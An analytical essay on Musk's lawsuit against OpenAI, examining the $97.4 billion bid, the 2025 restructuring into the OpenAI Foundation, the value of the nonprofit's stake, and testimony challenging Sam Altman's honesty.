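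Jonathan Macey of Yale Law School went further, saying it would concern the charity's beneficiaries if OpenAI preferred to sell to somebody else for less. His point is weaker if the lower offer better protects the mission, since a charity may reasonably accept less money to keep its technology from people who would misuse it. OpenAI would then have had to explain why giving up control served the mission better than keeping it, and Altman did not do that in Paris.

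Musk's wealth manager, Jared Birchall, testified in 2026 that Musk's group had made the bid because, as he understood it, Altman was negotiating with himself. TokenFeed, which reported the testimony, says the court struck it. The charge is exaggerated, since Altman had one vote among ten directors and, according to the BBC, had said in 2024 that he owned no stock in OpenAI. But he was both chief executive of the business that would gain its independence and a director of the charity that would give up control, which was a good reason for someone else to set the price.

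OpenAI's lawyers immediately pointed out that Musk's bid contradicted his lawsuit. He was suing on the theory that nobody could transfer the charity's assets for private gain, yet he was offering to buy them with a group of private investors. His lawyers could reply that, if the assets were going to be sold anyway, he wanted the charity to get full value. OpenAI later dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control, but it still had to settle how much of the business the nonprofit would own.

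### The claim that the bid was a sham

In its April 2025 counterclaims, OpenAI stated as fact what Altman had only guessed about Musk's motives. Its lawyers called the offer a "sham bid", a "stunt" and a "feint", and said Musk wanted to frighten investors, unsettle employees and complicate the restructuring. They argued that the offer was fraudulent as well as unfair, because it misled the public about the bidders' intentions.

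Some of the lawyers' evidence is telling. Ron Baron, whose firm was among the named bidders, said on CNBC that he had committed only $5 million, about 0.005 percent of the price. According to the lawyers, he also suggested that the aim was to get "behind the wall" at OpenAI. They pointed out that the buyers claimed to have based their price partly on financial projections, which OpenAI had never published or given to them. They also said the price was a joking reference to 974 Praf, a character in Iain Banks's science fiction novel *Look to Windward*. If they were right, Altman's own figure, a tenth of the bid, was derived from a joke. However, a small commitment from one investor does not show that the others lacked the money, and the offer could have been real even if its price contained a joke.

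The lawyers also complained that Musk was trying to raise the minimum valuation of the nonprofit. They cited a promise by Toberoff that the group would match or exceed any higher bid, although the BBC quotes him as saying only that it was "prepared to consider" doing so. The complaint shows that OpenAI took the bid seriously as a benchmark, even though Altman had brushed it off in an interview. The directors had to examine the offer formally, and the lawyers said OpenAI spent money on legal and financial analyses before the board rejected it.

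Gonzalez Rogers let the counterclaims go ahead in August 2025. Musk had invoked litigation privilege, a California rule that generally prevents people from suing over statements made as part of a court case. The judge found that his side's promotion of the bid in the media was too far removed from the litigation for the rule to apply, according to Mealey's *Musk Must Mount Fight Against UCL Counterclaims In OpenAI Suit, Judge Says* (2025). Her ruling decided only whether the allegations would amount to a valid claim if they were true, not whether the bid was a sham.

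The judge heard more about the bid at the trial in 2026. *OpenAI Judge Pauses Trial To Probe Musk Attys On $97B Bid* (Atkins, 2026) reports that on 30 April Musk's lawyers failed to object to a document during his cross-examination, which opened the way to potentially damaging evidence about the bid. With the jury out of the room, Birchall said he had discussed the offer with other members of the group but did not know whether any of them had first-hand information about OpenAI. As far as he knew, none of them had internal company documents. AIChief describes the judge as unconvinced and quotes her as "still struggling" with his account of the conversations behind such a large sum. Her doubts were about how the group had put the offer together, and she has not ruled on whether it was genuine.

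## How Altman described OpenAI's mission and structure

Altman has consistently said that OpenAI's mission never changed, only how it is funded. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the business, but it dropped the idea in May 2025. That October it settled on a structure in which the nonprofit owns about a quarter of the company and appoints its directors. Altman argues convincingly that donations could not have paid for OpenAI's work and that the nonprofit is now very rich. His account of how much the nonprofit controls is less convincing, and former colleagues have testified that he was dishonest with them.

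### The first defence, in March 2024

Musk's first suit alleged that OpenAI's ties to Microsoft had undermined its original purpose of creating open-source technology. Metz reports that in a memo to staff, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's strategy chief, rejected the description of the company as "a de facto subsidiary" and said it competed directly with Microsoft. Kwon also denied that GPT-4 was AGI and that the mission required OpenAI to open-source its models. Whether GPT-4 was AGI mattered because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI. The parts of Altman's own memo that the press reported were about Musk himself.

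Altman signed a joint post on 5 March with his co-founders Brockman, Sutskever, John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba (OpenAI, 2024). They said the mission meant building AGI safely and spreading its benefits widely. The nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others, but by 2017 they expected to need billions of dollars a year. They quoted an email Musk wrote in December 2018: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." They also published an email in which Sutskever told Musk it was "totally OK to not share the science" once they were closer to building AI, along with Musk's reply, "Yup".

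These emails badly damage Musk's complaint about open source, and they show he knew how expensive the work would be. They are weaker evidence about the nonprofit, because someone can agree to keep research private without agreeing that investors should profit from it.

### The plan to end the nonprofit's control

From 2019, investors and employees could earn profits from OpenAI only up to a cap. Profits above the cap would go to the nonprofit, which also controlled the business. In December 2024, OpenAI (2024) proposed replacing this structure with a public benefit corporation that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would get shares and turn to charitable work. The proposal was published under the company's name, not Altman's.

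OpenAI's main reason for restructuring was to raise money. It had raised $137 million in cash donations in its early years, and in 2019 it had estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion. It now needed more than that, and investors wanted ordinary shares. This is a good reason for removing the profit caps, but it does not explain why the nonprofit had to give up control. The closest OpenAI came to explaining that was its complaint that the board could not directly consider investors' interests, but the founders had designed the structure to put the mission ahead of those interests.

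In the same post, OpenAI acknowledged that it had reworded its mission. Its original goal was to advance AI for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The later version, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, omits that phrase. OpenAI said the new wording served the same goal, which is arguable, but the missing phrase is close to Musk's central complaint.

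Twelve former employees asked the court in April 2025, through Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, to hear their objections to the plan, as Goldman (2025) reported in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*. They argued that the nonprofit "would fundamentally violate its mission" if it agreed to give up its controlling role, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight* (2025). On that view, no price for the nonprofit's stake would have made the plan acceptable. They also considered the nonprofit structure essential for attracting researchers who cared about safety, according to The Decoder. One of the twelve, Todor Markov, accused Altman of misleading staff.

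Gonzalez Rogers rejected the brief. *Ex-OpenAI employee amici leave to file denied in Musk v*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes her explanation that the brief made factual assertions and did not help with the legal issues before her. She did not say the former employees were wrong. Within a month of their filing, OpenAI had dropped the part of the plan they objected to most.

### Altman's letter of May 2025

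In a letter to employees on 5 May 2025, which OpenAI (2025) published, Altman wrote that "OpenAI is not a normal company and never will be." He said the nonprofit would keep control and the for-profit arm would become a public benefit corporation with the same mission. He said OpenAI had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. He did not mention the former employees or Musk's lawsuit.

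Altman presented the decision as continuity. He wrote that OpenAI had started as a nonprofit and would remain one that controlled the for-profit, adding, "That will not change." But OpenAI had proposed changing that arrangement only four months earlier. Oreskovic (2025) wrote in *OpenAI's big reversal on its planned restructuring* that calling the move an about-face was "an understatement".

The letter also contains Altman's fullest written account of how the mission and the business fit together. He said the founders had not foreseen having products or needing hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing power. Many people around OpenAI in its early days had thought that only a few trusted people should have powerful AI. He now wanted to give it to everyone, which he called "democratic AI", and he described ChatGPT as one of the most direct ways he could imagine to fulfil the mission.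 By that reasoning, selling more ChatGPT subscriptions is charitable work, or close to it. The argument has some merit, since hundreds of millions of people use the product free. But any company with a popular product could make a similar argument, and it leaves the nonprofit with little to do that the business isn't already doing.

Altman wrote that the profit caps had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but not with many strong competitors. Competition makes it harder to raise money on worse terms than rivals offer. But it also makes enormous profits less likely for any one company, and if such profits were unlikely, the caps would have cost investors little. Investors who wanted the caps removed presumably thought profits had a fair chance of exceeding them, and the nonprofit was giving up its claim to that excess.

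Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, had a different objection. He said keeping the existing arrangement was no comfort because it had "failed to uphold the enterprise's nonprofit mission" (quoted in Axios, *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman*, 2025). In his view, OpenAI had been worse than its for-profit competitors at putting safety first, even with a nonprofit in charge.

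### What the nonprofit received in October 2025

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. Taylor (2025) announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that the nonprofit had become the OpenAI Foundation, with shares worth about $130 billion. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation holds 26 percent of the shares, Microsoft holds roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors hold the remaining 47 percent. The Foundation also received a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

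The nonprofit's 26 percent stake was worth more than the $97.4 billion that Musk's group had offered in February, and far more than the $30 billion that press reports in January 2025 had suggested for the nonprofit, a figure that Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) cites. But OpenAI's value had risen to about $500 billion by then, so the stake was a smaller share of the business than Musk's price had implied.

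The Foundation holds 26 percent of OpenAI Group but controls it through special voting rights, which let it appoint every director and replace them at any time. The Foundation's safety and security committee can also stop the release of a model. Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned against the original plan, credits the two attorneys general with winning 20 concessions, including a requirement that the company's directors consider only the mission when deciding on safety and security.

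The group called this a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan but "a significant downgrade" from the old structure, under which the nonprofit had management-level control of the business. On matters other than safety and security, directors can now balance the mission against shareholders' interests. Shareholders other than the nonprofit can remove directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any year. The nonprofit also lost its exclusive right to govern AGI once OpenAI builds it. All but one of the Foundation's directors initially sat on the company's board too, and a second was due to step down from it within a year. If directors who serve on both boards put the company first, the Foundation's power to hire and fire the company's directors will mean very little.

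Altman's best-known defence of the new structure came a few days later, during a quarrel with Musk on X. On 1 November, Musk wrote, "You stole a non-profit." Altman replied that he had helped turn "the thing you left for dead" into what should be the largest nonprofit ever, and that Musk knew "as well as anyone" that this required a structure like OpenAI's, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Musk, Altman Reignite Feud as OpenAI Reshapes Under New Foundation*. LatestLY's *Elon Musk vs Sam Altman* reproduces another post, in which Altman said Musk had wanted Tesla to take over OpenAI, with "no nonprofit at all", and asked, "can't we all just move on?"

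The point about Tesla is a fair criticism of Musk. It is harder to say whether OpenAI needed this structure. It needed investors, who may well have insisted on ordinary shares without caps. But OpenAI had also said its structure had to evolve when it proposed ending the nonprofit's control. It still raised enormous sums after dropping that proposal, so at least that part of what it had called necessary was not.

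### The "extremely large charity"

Altman made the same case to the jury in May 2026. Axios reports that he said it was difficult to "wrap my head around" the claim that he had stolen a charity, and argued that only a for-profit structure could have raised the money to develop safe and powerful AI. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI had created "this extremely large charity" through "a ton of hard work". When he added that Musk had tried to kill it, Musk's lawyer objected and the judge struck the remark from the record.

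Altman's strongest argument is the one about money. In March 2026, OpenAI announced a $122 billion funding round (OpenAI, 2026), about 890 times the $137 million it had raised in cash donations, and no plausible campaign for donations would have closed that gap.

Altman also said he did not believe he could have got "much more than $200 billion into a nonprofit", according to Daily Journal. The figure roughly holds up, but it depends on what one counts:

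- OpenAI's valuation after the March round was $852 billion, and 26 percent of that is about $222 billion. This is too high, because the valuation includes the $122 billion of new money, and issuing shares to the new investors reduced the Foundation's percentage.
- Before the new money, the business was worth $730 billion, and 26 percent of that is about $190 billion. This fits OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), in which the company put the Foundation's stake at over $180 billion.
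- The Foundation's tax filing for the end of 2025 lists rights to a further $26.8 billion in shares, presumably the warrant. Adding them gives about $217 billion.

Altman's figure therefore seems to depend on the warrant, which pays out only if OpenAI's share price rises enormously. Others on his side gave different figures at the trial. Brockman said the nonprofit had "over $150 billion worth of equity value", according to Gulf News' *OpenAI co-founder under fire in Musk trial over $30 billion stake*. Eddy, OpenAI's lawyer, gave a figure of roughly $200 billion in her closing argument, KTVU reports.

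Outsiders cannot easily check whether Altman could have got much more for the nonprofit, because OpenAI has not disclosed the profit caps in detail or the full terms of the warrant. Under the old structure, the nonprofit had a small stake, about 2 percent according to reports from 2023, but was also entitled to all profits above the caps. If OpenAI becomes as profitable as its investors hope, those profits could have been worth more than the Foundation's present shares.

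The OpenAI Foundation's wealth consists almost entirely of OpenAI shares. According to a New York Times report on its tax filing, quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), the Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended it with assets of $167 billion, more than any other American charity. It gave away about $41 million that year, or roughly a dollar for every $4,000 of its year-end assets. That comparison is harsh because the Foundation had held most of the assets for only two months. It has also promised $25 billion for health and for protecting society against AI's risks, but has set no timetable.

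American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5 percent of their investment assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion for the OpenAI Foundation. As Aprill explains in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, the rule does not apply because the Foundation still qualifies as a public charity. The Foundation's grants are growing, and Inside Philanthropy reports that Taylor has suggested $1 billion for 2026. OpenAI also filed confidentially in June to go public, which should eventually make the Foundation's stake easier to sell.

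### Whether OpenAI sidelined the nonprofit

Musk's lawyers argued that the for-profit company had come to control the charity, when the charity should have controlled the company. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026 and could not name any grants or research it had produced, according to JBizNews' *Altman Concludes Testimony in Musk Trial, Denies Nonprofit Promises*.

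When Molo, Musk's lawyer, asked Altman why the nonprofit had gone so long without full-time staff, Altman said its main asset was equity that it could not easily sell. He told the court that it had only very recently gained usable assets and become able to make grants, Daily Journal reports. He overstated this, since the nonprofit's 2024 tax filing, submitted under the name OpenAI, reports about $7.6 million in grants. The fact that Nadella did not know of any grants is therefore weaker evidence than Musk's lawyers wanted. A shortage of cash explains why a charity gives little away, but not how one with no full-time staff of its own could closely supervise one of the world's most important AI companies.

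Altman told the court that the nonprofit also has a "role to protect the technology and the impact on the world", according to *Altman Fires Back At Musk During OpenAI Trial Testimony* (2026). This is a better answer to Musk than the size of the endowment, because a rich charity can still have no say in what the company does. California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI* reports that Taylor likewise testified that the nonprofit's board controls both the Foundation and the company despite its minority stake.

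The nonprofit's board fired Altman in November 2023 for not being "consistently candid". He was back within days, and two of the directors who had removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats. Altman testified that the board asked him to return the next morning and that he agreed because he thought the company and its mission were in danger. Even if that is true, the episode suggests that a legal right to dismiss the chief executive is of little use if exercising it might cause the company to collapse. The Foundation's current powers are also legal rights, and its board has not yet had to test them in a similar conflict with the company's management.

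### Who gained personally

Legum's *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (2026) quotes Musk complaining in court that others had used his $38 million of "essentially free funding" to build an $800 billion company. Brockman was the easiest target for this argument. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that he testified his stake was worth almost $30 billion, and that Molo confronted him with a 2017 journal entry in which he had asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Brockman had invested nothing, and he admitted that he never gave the $100,000 he had pledged to the nonprofit in 2015. His stake alone is worth nearly a sixth of the Foundation's shares. Sutskever estimated his own stake at about $7 billion.

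Particle.news' *Leak of OpenAI Cap Table Highlights Microsoft’s Big Stake* describes a leaked 2026 list of OpenAI's shareholders that showed no equity for Altman, consistent with what he had said in 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports that Molo nonetheless told the jury Microsoft's money had enabled both Altman and Brockman to enrich themselves. The evidence that Altman had done so was indirect. OpenAI does business with several companies he has a financial interest in, including the payments firm Stripe, the chip maker Cerebras and the fusion energy company Helion, whose board he chaired until recently. Those deals create a conflict of interest because they could make him richer without his owning any of OpenAI, but they do not show that he restructured the charity for his own benefit.

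Altman answered that "at every step of the way" he had done his best to maximise the nonprofit's value. The jury had to decide how far to trust him on this claim about his intentions.

### The cross-examination on his honesty

Molo's first question to Altman was, "Are you completely trustworthy?" The jurors had already heard Sutskever confirm that he wrote a 2023 memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". They had also heard Toner say that the board had acted over Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to its oversight. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports testimony from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, that Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review, and that she did not believe he was telling the truth.

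Altman answered Molo, "I believe so." Ruwitch reports that he conceded he had not always told the truth in his life and had heard people call him a liar. When Molo asked whether he misled people in business, Altman first said he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson", according to DW. Molo pointed out that this was not the question, and Altman said, "I do not think so." He attributed his dismissal partly to "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

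Altman's accusers had their own disputes with him, and Sutskever later regretted his part in the dismissal and supported Altman's return. Sutskever also supported Altman on a central point, testifying that nobody had promised Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. But three senior people who had worked with Altman in different roles described similar behaviour under oath, and Altman answered them mostly in general terms.

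This does little to weaken the parts of his account that other evidence supports, such as the cost of building AGI and the approximate value of the Foundation's shares. It matters more where the main evidence is his own word, such as his reasons for removing the profit caps or his claim to have always put the nonprofit first. Murati's testimony is the most troubling for his defence of the present structure, because the Foundation's strongest remaining power is to block the release of an unsafe model. It can use that power well only if the company's executives tell it the truth about which models they have reviewed.
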